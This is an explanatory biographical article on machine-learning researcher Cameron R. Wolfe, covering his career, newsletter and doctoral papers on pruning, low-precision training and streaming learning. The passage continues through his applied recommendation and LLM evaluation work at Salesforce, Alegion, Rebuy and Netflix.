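# Cameron R. Wolfe: Research Career and the Deep (Learning) Focus Newsletter

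## Education and career, from Austin to Netflix

Cameron R. Wolfe is a machine-learning researcher at Netflix who also writes Deep (Learning) Focus, a newsletter of long technical explanations of artificial intelligence (AI) research. The newsletter is named after deep learning, the branch of AI that trains neural networks with many layers. Wolfe is probably better known for the newsletter than for any single paper. It had over 51,000 subscribers by May 2026, and Sebastian Raschka, who writes the newsletter Ahead of AI, calls it a favourite in an endorsement on its front page. Wolfe is not the medical researcher of the same name at Duke University.

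Wolfe came to the newsletter by way of a doctorate at Rice University and several company jobs, most of which overlapped with the degree. He gives the dates and titles on his home page, *Leveraging AI to solve practical problems at scale*:

| Years | Where | Position or degree |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | University of Texas at Austin | BSc, computer science |
| 2019–2021 | Salesforce (business software) | Data science intern, year round |
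| 2020–2023 | Rice University, Houston | PhD, computer science, under Anastasios Kyrillidis |
| 2021–2023 | Alegion (data labelling) | Research scientist |
| 2023–2024 | Rebuy Engine (recommendations for online shops) | Director of AI |
| 2024 onwards | Netflix | Senior machine learning scientist |

Other records mostly match this. The 2023 entry in the alumni list of OptimaLab, Kyrillidis's research group at Rice, gives a PhD begun in 2020 on "theories and perspectives on practical deep learning", a first position as director of AI at Rebuy, and a current one at Netflix. A company directory, The Org's *Cameron R. Wolfe*, gives months for some of the jobs: Salesforce from May 2019 to March 2021, Alegion from then until February 2023, and Rebuy from that month on. It also lists two earlier internships, one in engineering at Sisu in 2017 and one at Q2ebanking in summer 2018 on machine learning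 for banking automation. The directory gives 2024 as the year of the doctorate, but only as an expected date, in a profile that still lists Wolfe as enrolled at Rice. The better date is 2023, which both the home page and the adviser's list give.

### From mechanical engineering to neural networks

Beyond the dates, this account relies mainly on what Wolfe said in two podcast interviews from 2023, Stack Overflow's *Balancing a PhD program with a startup career* and Conversations on Applied AI's *Cameron Wolfe*. He first programmed in the summer after high school, when he had been without a job for about two weeks and tried an online coding course out of boredom. He enjoyed it and thought it would be funny to change his major to this, but it seemed too early. He went to Austin in 2016 to study mechanical engineering, which he did not much like.

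UT Austin's Freshman Research Initiative puts first-year students into working research groups, called streams. The university started it as a pilot with 43 students in spring 2006, because too many undergraduates were waiting until their third or fourth year to do any research. About 1,100 new students now join each year, across 36 areas of science, according to UT Austin's *For 20 Years a UT Initiative Has Put First-Year Students...* (2026). Of the more than 16,000 students who have taken part, more than 350 have co-authored a scientific publication, or roughly one in 45.

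Wolfe wanted a stream with some programming in it. He says it was luck that the one he joined worked on AI. The man who ran it was also a mechanical engineer by training. The stream belonged to the university's Neural Networks Research Group, and Wolfe stayed with the group for three years and published a couple of papers with it. He had taken almost no computer science classes when he started, so he learned neural networks first and the foundations afterwards. He didn't finish changing his major until the end of his third year, which left all the computer science coursework for his fourth.

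### Gradient descent and hill climbing

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and training means finding parameters that make it small. The standard method, gradient descent, uses calculus to work out which way to change each parameter to reduce the loss, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats. Wolfe's undergraduate group used methods that don't need calculus. When Stack Overflow's host asked how that could work, Wolfe described hill climbing, a very simple relative of those methods, which changes the parameters at random and keeps the change only if the loss falls.

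A network that multiplies its input by a single parameter w is enough to show the difference. For the input 2, the right answer is 6. The loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)², so the best value of w is 3. If w starts at 1, the output is 2, the error is −4 and the loss is 16.

The next step in gradient descent is to calculate how fast the loss changes with w. The loss changes with the output at a rate of 2 × (−4) = −8, and the output changes with w at a rate of 2, so the loss changes with w at a rate of −8 × 2 = −16. Multiplying rates like this is the chain rule, which Wolfe describes as the one rule that underlies pretty much everything in modern AI. Because the result is negative, a small increase in w lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, w rises by 1.6 to 2.6 and the loss drops from 16 to 0.64. A second step raises w to 2.92 and reduces the loss to about 0.03.

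Hill climbing has no such guide. Suppose the first random change is −0.5. Then w = 0.5 and the loss rises to 25, so we discard the change. The next change is +0.7, which gives w = 1.7 and a loss of 6.76, so we keep it. A third change of +0.4 brings w to 2.1 and the loss to 3.24. After three attempts, hill climbing still has a much higher loss than gradient descent had after one.

The gap widens quickly with size. In a network with a million parameters, a small random change to all of them lies almost entirely in directions that don't affect the loss. On average, it changes the loss by roughly a thousandth as much as a step of the same length along the gradient, and half the time it increases the loss. Hill climbing has the advantage of needing only a score, so it works even where there is no slope to calculate, such as when choosing among six gear sizes.

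Genetic algorithms, the methods Wolfe worked on in Austin, apply the same idea to a whole population of candidates. Those with better scores, called fitness, survive each round, and the next generation comes from combining them and altering them at random. In *Functional Generative Design of Mechanisms with Recurrent Neural Networks and Novelty Search*, Wolfe, Tutum and Miikkulainen (2019) evolved 150 small neural networks over 40 generations. Each network designed a gear mechanism by adding one gear at a time, and its fitness was how much its design differed from the most unusual designs of earlier generations. They built the most novel mechanism of each generation with 3D-printed parts and measured how far it could pull a small car along a track. The best pulled the car 27.5 inches, compared with 19.8 inches for the best from a run that evolved lists of gears without a neural network.

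The networks had learned a usable design rule, pairing large gears with small ones, which let them fit complicated mechanisms into a small space. But the comparison seems to rest on one run of each method, and another pair of runs might have shown a smaller difference. Wolfe and colleagues published the work in the proceedings of GECCO, an evolutionary computation conference held in Prague in July 2019.

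Almost everything Wolfe has worked on since uses gradient descent, as do the large language models (LLMs) that much of the newsletter covers. An LLM is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, after which it can answer questions and write. Its loss is low when it gives a high probability to the piece that comes next. Training an LLM from scratch is expensive, so developers usually fine-tune an existing one, training it further for a particular task or behaviour.

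The one-parameter network shows why this saves work. Suppose the right answer for the input 2 changes from 6 to 7. One step of gradient descent from the trained value, 2.92, reduces the loss to about 0.05, while one step from the original starting value, 1, leaves the loss at 1.

### A doctorate alongside a job

Wolfe knew from his time in the research group that he wanted to continue in AI, so he applied to doctoral programmes. Seventeen rejected him and one, at Rice, accepted him. He did not explain the rejections in the Stack Overflow interview. His late change of major may have contributed. If he applied that winter to start in 2020, he would have had little more than a term of core computer science courses to show alongside his research.

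At Rice he moved from evolutionary methods to what he calls more standard, mainstream deep learning, and wrote a thesis on simple ways to make neural networks cheaper and easier to train and use. Kyrillidis has similar interests, and in May 2023 Rice announced that he had won an Amazon Research Award for a project on "efficient and affordable" transformers, the type of network used in LLMs.

The unusual part of the doctorate was that Wolfe had a job all the way through it. He told Stack Overflow that he had been unemployed for a total of about three days. He credits Rice, which asks relatively little coursework of its doctoral students: he could take one class a semester and divide the rest of his time between research and whatever job he had. The Salesforce internship had begun in the summer after his third year at Austin and simply carried on into the PhD, Alegion followed in the month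 it ended, and the move to Rebuy came before the degree was finished. (In the Conversations on Applied AI interview Wolfe tells it as though Rebuy came after graduation. But he was already its director of AI when he told Stack Overflow that his defence was about two and a half weeks off.)

None of this seems to have slowed him down. OptimaLab lists seven doctorates among its alumni from 2023 to 2025. Going by the dates, Wolfe's and one other took three years, and the rest took between four and six. The group is small, and people leave doctorates at different points for many reasons, but this is some evidence that a job doesn't have to delay the degree.

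Wolfe had written papers on recommendation systems at Salesforce, but he told Conversations on Applied AI that including them in his thesis was a touchy subject because of intellectual property. The papers are public but not part of the thesis, so some of his research from those years did not count towards the degree. A student who hopes to use work done for an employer in a thesis would do well to settle who owns it first.

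### Turning away from academic publishing

The same interviewer asked whether Wolfe had considered staying in academia. Wolfe said he had enjoyed the research but was put off by publishing it. Within his first three or four semesters, he had tried to publish four or five papers. He said the typical paper is rejected several times, and is revised and resubmitted each time. He attributed this to the number of people doing AI research, which makes the bar for acceptance extremely high, and to the way papers are reviewed. Conferences receive so many papers that they must recruit a great many reviewers, including some first-year doctoral students, so acceptance depends partly on who reads the paper. He found the process demotivating and said it "took the fun out of it".

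Research in a company suited him better because the aim is mostly to find what works and put it into the product, whether or not a publication follows. He also likes teaching, which he already did through the newsletter, and he could imagine teaching a university class one day. He thought it unlikely that he would put much effort into conference papers again.

Suppose this noise means that each conference accepts a certain good paper with even odds, independently of the others. The paper then has a seven in eight chance of getting in within three attempts. Its authors lose months and a good deal of morale, but probably not the publication. Wolfe's experience is at least compatible with this. He recalled that three of the five papers in his thesis had been accepted by the time of the interview and the other two were awaiting resubmission. But the same noise makes peer review a less reliable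 filter, because a weak paper with a one in five chance at each conference gets in almost half the time if it also has three attempts.

Wolfe's complaint weakens the case for trusting an acceptance or rejection on its own much more than it weakens the case for having peer review. Reviewers with no stake in a paper raise objections that the authors must answer or fix, which can improve the paper even when the decision is nearly random. Some of Wolfe's thesis papers contain mathematical proofs about how a training method behaves, and a careful outside reader may catch a mistake in a proof that sales figures would never reveal. A company's test of a new method shows whether it works for that company's product and customers. The company also has no obligation to publish the result, least of all when the method failed.

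## Doctoral research on cheaper and simpler training

Wolfe calls his doctorate a "Frankenstein thesis". Its five papers share a practical aim but not a topic. In the Conversations on Applied AI interview, he said that for people to adopt a new method, it must not require too much money or time, it must perform well, and it must be simple, because a method that is hard to implement is prone to bugs and puts people off even when it works.

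Wolfe described the papers by kind, without titles. Four of his papers clearly match the descriptions: *i-SpaSP* (2021) and *How much pre-training is enough to discover a good subnetwork?* (2021), both on pruning, *Cold Start Streaming Learning for Deep Networks* (2022), and *Better Schedules for Low Precision Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2024). Wolfe wrote all four with Kyrillidis, and Qihan Wang and Junhyung Lyle Kim also co-wrote the pre-training paper. The fifth is probably Demon or REX, which Wolfe wrote with Chen and Kyrillidis on schedules for other training settings. OptimaLab's alumni list gives a phrase about practical deep learning for his doctorate, which may be the thesis title.

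### Pruning in seconds

Pruning removes parts of a neural network to reduce the memory and computation needed to run it, while trying to preserve its accuracy. The parts can be single weights or whole neurons, the units that each combine their inputs and pass on one number, called the activation. Removing whole neurons is more practical because it leaves a smaller, ordinary network that runs faster without special software. Choosing which neurons to remove is difficult because there are about 10²⁹ ways to keep 50 neurons out of 100.

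An earlier method, greedy forward selection, starts with an empty network and adds one neuron at a time, trying out the candidates at each step to see which lowers the loss most. It works well and comes with a mathematical guarantee, but it is slow. i-SpaSP keeps a guarantee and drops most of the searching. It adapts an algorithm from signal processing that reconstructs a signal with few non-zero components. To keep s neurons in a layer, it repeats four steps:

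1. Measure the residual, the difference between the full network's output and the pruned network's output on a sample of data. At the start the pruned network is empty, so the residual is the whole output.
2. Score each neuron by how strongly its outgoing weights point towards the residual, and select the 2s neurons with the highest scores.
3. Merge these with the s neurons kept from the previous round.
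4. Cut the merged set back to the s neurons with the largest total activations.

Suppose four neurons, A, B, C and D, feed one output, and we want to keep one of them. Their activations are 5, 2, 1 and 4, and their outgoing weights are 0.1, 3, 4 and 0.5, so the full output is 0.5 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 12.5. C and B, which have the largest weights, have the two highest scores. B has the larger activation of the two, so we keep B, which supplies 6 of the 12.5, more than any other neuron. Choosing by activation alone would have kept A, which supplies 0.5, and choosing by score alone would have kept C, which supplies 4.

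Wolfe and Kyrillidis prove that after t rounds on a two-layer network, the error in the pruned network's output is at most

‖W‖ × (0.444ᵗ × a + (14 + 7/√s) × e)

Here ‖W‖ is the size of the output weights, a measures the activations of all the neurons, and e is the total activation that the best s neurons would leave out. The term with a almost vanishes after 20 rounds, when 0.444ᵗ is below one ten-millionth. The remaining term depends on e, which depends on how unevenly the network spreads its activity. Keeping twice as many neurons roughly halves the bound if the activations, sorted from largest to smallest, fall off as 1/i², and cuts it to about an eighth if they fall off as 1/i⁴.

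The proof assumes that the output weights satisfy the restricted isometry property, meaning that multiplying by them roughly preserves the length of any vector with at most 4s non-zero entries, where s is the number of neurons kept. Wolfe and Kyrillidis suspect that this assumption is mild and leave checking it to future work, but it looks quite restrictive. It can hold only if the layer has at least 4s outputs. For a network that sorts handwritten digits into ten classes, the guarantee would therefore apply only to pruning down to one or two hidden neurons. Between two layers of equal width, it would apply only when pruning keeps at most a quarter of the neurons.

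The method works well in practice without the guarantee. On one block of ResNet34, an image-recognition network, i-SpaSP took roughly 10 seconds, while the fastest version of greedy forward selection they timed took more than 1,000. They then pruned and fine-tuned the whole network on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The pruned network used 27% less computation and reached 73.5% accuracy, compared with 73.4% for the full network. A later version of greedy forward selection reached 73.3% with 48% less computation, so i-SpaSP's faster pruning came with a smaller reduction in the network's computation.

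The test closest to today's language models involved removing attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, from a text model called multilingual BERT. Keeping 40% of the heads with i-SpaSP lowered accuracy on a language-inference task from 71.0% to 68.1%, compared with 67.3% for a standard rule of thumb and 66.4% for removing heads at random. On Wolfe's own tests, i-SpaSP needs little computation and is simple (the scoring takes a few lines of code), but it performs only about as well as its rivals.

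### How long to train before pruning

Pruning usually comes after full training, so it reduces the computation needed to run a network but not to train it. In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which is that a large, randomly initialised network contains a small subnetwork, the winning ticket, that could reach similar accuracy if trained alone from the same starting weights. If so, much of the large network's training may be avoidable, but the usual way to find the ticket is to train the large network first. Later researchers found good subnetworks well before training had finished, and Wolfe and colleagues studied how early in training they can be found.

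They analysed a two-layer network pruned by greedy forward selection. Their bound on the loss of a subnetwork built in k steps has some terms that shrink as 1/k, plus a term for the loss that remains in the large network. More pruning steps cannot remove that last term, only more training can. To make it small enough, the number of training steps t must be at least of the order of

log(k) / −log(1 − cd/m²)

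where m is the number of training examples, d is the number of values in each input and c is a constant.

This threshold grows roughly with the square of the dataset's size, although Wolfe and colleagues describe it as logarithmic. When x is small, −log(1 − x) is close to x, so the formula gives a threshold of roughly m² log(k)/(cd). Twice as much data would need about four times as much training.

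In their experiments, the amount of training needed grew much more slowly with the amount of data. They trained MobileNetV2, a compact image network, on 10,000 and then 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and pruned it every 20,000 steps. With 10,000 images, the pruned network stopped improving after 40,000 steps, at about 86% accuracy. With 50,000 images, it leveled off after 60,000 steps, at just under 92%. Five times as much data therefore needed about one and a half times as much training, though this ratio is rough because the measurements were 20,000 steps apart. The results are compatible with the theorem, which gives a sufficient amount of training, not the minimum. In both, more data calls for more training, but the theorem gives little indication of how much more.

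The saving could still be large. On ImageNet, a ResNet34 pruned after 50 of the planned 150 passes over the data reached 71.7% accuracy, against 72.7% when pruned at the end. Someone willing to lose one percentage point of accuracy could skip two thirds of the initial training. But the paper offers no new way to tell when to prune, and the formula can't be used for this because nobody knows c in advance. The paper mainly analyses a method rather than proposing one, so Wolfe's test of simplicity hardly applies to it.

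### Training with fewer bits

Computers store each number in a network as a row of bits. Eight bits can represent 256 values and three bits only 8, so lower precision means coarser rounding. Lower precision also reduces computation. By the measure Wolfe and Kyrillidis use, the computation needed for a multiplication is proportional to the product of the two numbers' bit widths, so multiplying two 3-bit numbers takes 9/64, or about 14%, of the computation needed for two 8-bit numbers.

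Earlier researchers had found that repeatedly raising and lowering the precision during training could save computation and even improve accuracy, but they had tried essentially one pattern. Wolfe and Kyrillidis compared ten, built from four curves that rise at different rates. Some patterns jump back to the lowest precision after each rise, and others come down gradually.

For example, a training run of 64,000 steps could have eight cycles of 8,000, with precision rising linearly from 3 to 8 bits in each cycle and rounded to the nearest whole number. Each cycle would have 800 steps at 3 bits, then 1,600 each at 4, 5, 6 and 7 bits, and 800 at 8 bits. The forward pass, in which the network computes its output, would on average take about 51% of the computation needed at a constant 8 bits. The total reduction would be smaller because the gradients stay at 8 bits throughout.

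On CIFAR images, nearly all the schedules beat constant precision while using less computation. ImageNet was less forgiving: the schedules that saved most lost 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, while the most cautious ones still came out ahead of the baseline. In a small language model trained on newspaper text, the most aggressive schedules cut the cost from over 9 to 5.5 billion bit operations and slightly improved its predictions. Overall, more computation tended to buy more accuracy, so the choice of schedule works as a dial between the two. (Readers who want to use the paper's closing advice should check the labels. "Large" schedules are the ones with large savings when the paper defines its groups, but the recommendations near the end have "small" and "large" the wrong way round.)

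To explain why aggressive schedules lose accuracy, Wolfe and Kyrillidis tested when during training low precision does harm. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 at 3 bits for part of the time and at 8 bits for the rest. The network reached 92.23% accuracy without any 3-bit training, but 91.64% when it spent the first 128,000 steps at 3 bits, even though a full course of 8-bit training followed. When the same 128,000 steps began 16,000 steps later, accuracy was 92.08%, so the delay removed about three quarters of the loss in accuracy.

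This resembles earlier findings on critical learning periods, in which networks that saw blurred images for too long at the start never caught up. A plausible reason is that a network forms its broad features early and refines them for the rest of training. If coarse rounding distorts those features, later training at higher precision refines a worse solution. The experiments show the damage but don't establish this as the cause. The damage is modest. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by a full percentage point only after 256,000 steps at 3 bits, four times the length of a normal training run, though on ImageNet 25 passes over the data were enough to lose half a point.

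The main weakness concerns cost, the first of Wolfe's tests. The graphics processors (GPUs) of the time could not calculate with arbitrary numbers of bits, so Wolfe and Kyrillidis simulated low precision on a single ordinary GPU. They calculated the savings by counting operations rather than measuring time or electricity. A schedule is simple to write down, but one that passes through 3, 5 and 7 bits saves time or electricity only on hardware that can exploit those widths.

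### Learning from one example at a time

Ordinary training passes over a fixed dataset many times, whereas streaming learning updates the network on each new example as it arrives, which suits a system that must adapt immediately. The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. If a network is trained on 500 pictures of cats and then 500 of dogs, answering "dog" every time gives a low loss during the second half, so gradient descent pushes the parameters towards that answer and overwrites what the network had learned about cats.

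Earlier methods limited the harm by training the network on part of the data and then freezing most of its parameters. The three methods that Wolfe and Kyrillidis compared with their own froze between 75% and 95% of them. A network trained this way depends heavily on its first batch of data. Wolfe and Kyrillidis propose Cold Start Streaming Learning (CSSL), which relies on two familiar techniques, updates every parameter, and can begin from random values.

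One is replay, in which CSSL stores past examples in a buffer and mixes a random selection of them into every update, so that forgetting cats raises the loss again. When the buffer is full, CSSL deletes a random example from the class that has the most. The other is data augmentation, which alters each picture before the network processes it. CSSL crops, flips and distorts pictures, and blends pairs of them, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets a label in the same proportions. This gives the network varied versions of a limited set of stored images. Wolfe and Kyrillidis regard the augmentation as the key to the method's performance.

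They score a method by dividing its accuracy at each test by that of a network trained in the ordinary way on the same classes, and then averaging. A stream-trained network that gets 60% and then 63%, where ordinary training gets 80% and 70%, scores (0.75 + 0.90)/2 = 0.825. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, CSSL scored up to 0.974 when it started from pre-trained parameters. REMIND, the strongest earlier method on ImageNet, scored 0.790 with the same number of trainable parameters. The ImageNet scores depend much more on storage:

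| Method | 1.5 GB buffer | 8 GB buffer |
|---|---|---|
| REMIND, with as many trainable parameters as CSSL | 0.869 | 0.873 |
| CSSL, images in memory | 0.740 | 0.873 |
| CSSL, JPEG images on disk | 0.899 | 0.951 |
| CSSL, JPEG images on disk, pre-trained | 0.909 | 0.964 |

JPEG compression makes such a difference because 1.5 GB holds about 100,000 compressed images but only 10,000 uncompressed ones. CSSL is therefore a good choice on a cloud server but a poor one on a small device without a disk. Updating all the parameters also slows each update. Wolfe and Kyrillidis suggest that CSSL could, for example, train a model that proposes labels to human annotators while they build a dataset from scratch. This was close to the business of Alegion, where Wolfe worked at the time.

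Wolfe told Conversations on Applied AI that he had expected it to be impossible to prove anything about this set-up. He and Kyrillidis proved a bound on the error rate, but for networks far larger than any they trained. The theorem requires a width that grows with the number of examples and with the sixth power of the number of layers. With 50,000 examples, 18 layers, one replayed example per update and the unknown constant taken as 1, each layer would need about 10¹⁷ neurons, whereas the widest layers of the 18-layer network in their experiments have 512 channels.

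Another gap is in the step of the proof that converts errors during the stream into errors on future data. That step normally requires examples drawn independently from a single source. A stream that shows all the cats before any dogs violates this requirement, and it is the kind of stream that causes forgetting. The experiments are much better evidence for CSSL than the theorem is. They also support the claim that CSSL is simple, since it replaces a multi-stage training procedure with a single loop.

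### Networks too large for one processor

Wolfe also worked in larger teams on graph networks, which handle data made of nodes and links, such as people and their friendships. In each layer, every node combines its own features with those of its neighbours. *GIST* (2021), on which Wolfe was the corresponding author, is a way to train very wide graph networks on several GPUs. It randomly divides the neurons in each hidden layer into groups and gives each GPU a narrow network made from one group per layer. The GPUs train these networks separately for a while and copy the weights back into the full network, which GIST then randomly divides again.

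With two GPUs, each round trains only half of the weights between two hidden layers, because the other half connect neurons in different groups. The groups are reshuffled repeatedly so that every weight is eventually trained. Wolfe and his co-authors used the method to train a network with 32,768 neurons in its hidden layer, eight times as many as fit on one GPU, on a graph of Amazon products. The accompanying proof concerns two-layer networks of infinite width and assumes that all nodes have a similar number of links. That is unlikely in a shopping graph, where a few products are far more popular than the rest.

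PipeGCN, which Cheng Wan, Wolfe and several co-authors presented at the ICLR conference in 2022, reduces the time GPUs spend waiting for data when a graph is split among many of them. Each GPU needs features of neighbouring nodes stored on the others, and it normally sits idle until they arrive. PipeGCN lets it continue with the features from the previous training step while new ones are in transit. This raised throughput, the amount of training done per second, by 1.7 to 28.5 times at about the same accuracy. It also adds some complexity, since the software must keep track of out-of-date features. Wolfe was one of several authors, so his own contribution is harder to judge from this paper than from those with Kyrillidis.

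### Pruning and low precision in language models

The experiments in these papers were small by current standards, but the problems they addressed have grown. *Understanding and Improving Efficiency in Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, 2025) lists memory, energy and the speed of moving data as obstacles to training large language models.

In 2023, Wolfe told Stack Overflow that pruning might explain why OpenAI could offer GPT-3.5 Turbo at a tenth of the earlier price. He also suggested distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, as a possible explanation. He was speculating, but developers have since openly combined the two techniques. For Nemotron Nano 2, released in 2025, NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model mainly at 8-bit precision, pruned it to 9 billion, and used distillation to recover the lost quality. Before pruning, the model had at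 least 60 times as many parameters as the multilingual BERT that Wolfe pruned.

Later in 2025, NVIDIA researchers lowered precision further by training another model with 12 billion parameters mostly at 4 bits. It scored 62.58% on a demanding knowledge test, compared with 62.62% for an 8-bit version. The researchers kept the most sensitive parts of the network at higher precision throughout training instead of cycling the precision of the whole network. But they also found that switching to 16 bits late in training narrowed the remaining gap in loss, which fits the rule in Wolfe and Kyrillidis's schedules that training should end at high precision.

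## Applied work at Salesforce, Alegion, Rebuy and Netflix

In his company jobs, Wolfe applied neural networks mainly to online shopping and later to film and television. The public record of this work includes two research papers from Salesforce and an engineering article from Netflix, but little about his time at Alegion and Rebuy beyond his own account.

### Classifying products at Salesforce

Wolfe worked on Salesforce's Commerce Cloud, software that other companies use to run online shops. He told Conversations on Applied AI that he wrote part of its content-based recommendation system, which suggests products similar to the one a shopper is looking at. The system used versions of BERT that took in each product's images and description. Such a system compares products by turning each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar products.

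Wolfe's first Salesforce paper, *E-Stitchup* (2019), uses embeddings to classify products when few of them have labels. A large pre-trained network produces the embeddings, and a much smaller one classifies them. To create more training examples, the method combines pairs of embeddings and mixes their labels to match, much as CSSL does with pictures. The most successful version also softens the labels further, so the network is no longer trained to predict classes with complete certainty. On a public dataset of about 44,000 fashion products, with only a tenth used for training, this version raised the AUC from 0.9582 to 0.9812.

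AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of shirts a classifier accepts against the share of other products it wrongly accepts, as the score required for acceptance falls. The area under it equals the chance that a random shirt scores higher than a random product of another kind. Suppose two shirts score 0.9 and 0.6, while a shoe and a hat score 0.7 and 0.2. The shirt scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. In Wolfe's test, the share of wrongly ordered pairs, averaged over all the classes, fell from about 4.2% to 1.9%.

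Wolfe reported AUC because accuracy depended on a cut-off. If no class scored above it, the classifier put the product in a "none" class, which was correct for kinds of product absent from the training data. A higher cut-off catches more of these unfamiliar products but also rejects more familiar ones. AUC doesn't depend on a single cut-off, but a shop using the classifier has to choose one. At the cut-off that balanced overall accuracy with accuracy on unfamiliar products, the version with the best AUC got about 82% right on both, and the versions without the extra softening got about 83%. No cut-off gave the ordinary classifier such a balance, so mixing embeddings clearly helped, but the case for the extra softening is weaker than it appears from AUC alone.

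Every shop sorts its products differently. For the second paper, *Exceeding the Limits of Visual-Linguistic Multi-Task Learning* (2021), Wolfe and Keld Lundgaard of Salesforce trained one network on 1,000 classification tasks from hundreds of shops. Each task was to predict either a product's type, such as "shirt", or its place in the shop's full hierarchy of categories. The tasks shared a version of BERT, and each had its own small output module. Tasks with more labels got larger modules, because large modules tended to overfit when a task had few examples.

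Each training step used examples from a single task, so the results depended on how often each task was chosen. Wolfe sampled each task with probability proportional to Nᵅ, where N is the task's number of examples, and lowered α from 1 to 0.1 during training. With one task of 10,000 examples and another of 100, the smaller would get about 1% of the steps at the start and 39% at the end. The network could therefore learn quickly from the larger tasks before training more often on the smaller ones.

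The table gives average accuracy on the same 100 tasks throughout:

| Tasks tested | Separate models | One model for 100 tasks | One model for 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 61.50% | 73.29% | 74.98% |
| The 10 with most data | 72.33% | 69.30% | 67.02% |
| The 10 with least data | 34.40% | 54.39% | 57.08% |

Small tasks gained a lot from what the network learned from other tasks, but the largest had enough data to do better with their own models. A company could give its few largest customers their own models and use the shared one for everyone else. The shared model has about 250 million parameters, whereas 1,000 separate models would have 110 billion in total. The benefit of going from 100 tasks to 1,000 is less certain, because a 100-task model averaged 75.48% in an earlier test with different settings.

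The shops' data is private, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment. Both papers measure how well a network classifies products, which should help recommendations, but neither measures whether shoppers bought more.

### Labelling video at Alegion

Wolfe told Stack Overflow that Alegion specialised in labelling video, which means marking it up so that a network can learn from it. This is laborious because someone labelling traffic footage may have to mark every car in every frame, and a one-minute clip at 30 frames a second has 1,800 frames.

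The fullest description of the job is in *Cameron R. Wolfe, Ph.D*, the recruitment site Stackforce's copy of a career profile that Wolfe appears to have written. He helped guide the company's AI strategy, wrote technical marketing material and supported the sales team.

The main project he describes is a system that proposed labels and learned from people's corrections in real time, an approach close to the streaming learning in his thesis. By his account, it more than doubled labelling efficiency on "select" tasks.

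The word "select" matters because the time saved depends on how often the system's proposed boxes are right. Suppose it takes ten seconds to draw a box around a car and two seconds to check a proposed one, and that people redraw every wrong box from scratch. The system then halves the total time only if at least 70% of its proposals are right. If only 20% are right, checking takes as much time as the proposals save. Doubling the speed is plausible for common objects in clear footage, but that is weak evidence of how much time the system would save on difficult footage.

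### Retrieval and ranking at Rebuy

Rebuy sells search and recommendation tools to online shops, many of which have no AI team. When Wolfe spoke to Conversations on Applied AI in 2023, about 7,200 merchants used Rebuy, mostly through an app for Shopify, a platform for building online shops. Merchants can add rules, such as promoting a product for a certain search term, and run A/B tests, which show different versions of a page to different shoppers and compare the results.

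Most shoppers are anonymous for most of a visit because they log in only at checkout, so the system must rely largely on what they view and add to the cart. Wolfe described the usual solution as having two stages, retrieval and ranking. Suppose a shopper at a camping shop with 20,000 products looks at a titanium mug and a lightweight sleeping mat, then opens the page for a two-person tent.

1. Before the visit, a large neural network has already turned every product's text and images into an embedding. Product details change slowly, so the network can take hours over this.
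2. When the page opens, the system searches for the 100 products whose embeddings are most similar to the tent's. This is retrieval.
3. The system averages the embeddings of everything the shopper has viewed, which here means the mug, the mat and the tent.
4. For each of the 100 candidates, a small model combines this average with the candidate's own embedding and estimates the chance that the shopper will buy it. This is ranking.
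5. The page shows the candidates with the highest estimates first.

With invented numbers, four of the candidates might come out like this:

| Candidate | Similarity to the tent | Estimated chance of purchase | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralight one-person tent | 0.90 | 2.1% | 1 |
| Ultralight tarp | 0.74 | 1.6% | 2 |
| Groundsheet | 0.71 | 1.2% | 3 |
| Six-person family tent | 0.93 | 0.2% | 58 |

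The family tent is the closest match to the page but falls to 58th place because the shopper has been looking at light equipment for one person. Only the first step happens in advance. The other steps must finish before the shopper notices a delay, so the ranking model is small and considers few products. At a tenth of a millisecond per product, it would need two seconds for the whole catalogue but only a hundredth of a second for 100 candidates.

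The price of this speed is that ranking can't recover a product that retrieval has missed. A search for products similar to a tent finds mostly tents, which are of little use to someone who has just chosen one. Collaborative filtering, another common retrieval method, uses the behaviour of other customers instead, so it might find a stove that people often buy with the tent. (Wolfe said that Netflix originally proposed the method, but it dates from the early 1990s, before Netflix existed.)

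Wolfe was explaining how such systems typically work, so Rebuy's system may have differed in detail. He gave no figures for its effect on sales. In the career profile, he lists three notable projects: a personalised ranking model, a search engine built from scratch and a conversational search tool that used large language models.

The conversational tool was probably Rebuy Assistant, which Rebuy began developing soon after ChatGPT came out. It asks shoppers about their preferences and guides them to suitable products. Rebuy first placed it in the shopping cart, where it asked shoppers whether they had found everything they wanted. Wolfe thought it useful only for open-ended searches. His example was someone asking what to take camping, a question that keyword search handles badly. People who know exactly what they want might find a conversation more annoying than a search box.

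### Writing and translation at Netflix

Wolfe joined Netflix's promotional writing team in May 2024, moved to the Globalization team in January 2025, and became a staff research scientist there in March 2026. These dates come from the profile on Stackforce. His home page is out of date and lists only the first role.

Netflix's Globalization team translates and adapts the service for different countries, including its menus, subtitles and dubbing, in more than 30 languages. Wolfe says he now leads research on the team, focusing on multimodal language models, which handle data such as images or sound as well as text.

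More public detail is available about a project on promotional writing, although the article about it appeared after Wolfe had changed teams. sysdesign-wiki's *Evaluating Netflix Show Synopses with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) summarises the article, which Wolfe wrote with Gabriela Alessio and Cameron Taylor. Netflix has hundreds of thousands of synopses, the short descriptions that help members choose what to watch, and uses LLMs to check their quality. Writers can then fix a poor synopsis weeks or months before a show comes out.

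The team first needed expert writers to agree on what a good synopsis was, but they often disagreed when scoring synopses from 1 to 4. Agreement rose to about 80% after Netflix switched to pass or fail on each criterion, let the writers consult past examples and gave them a searchable list of common errors. Several writers then scored each synopsis in a new set, an LLM combined their scores, and the writers reviewed cases where they had disagreed substantially. This produced about 600 reference examples.

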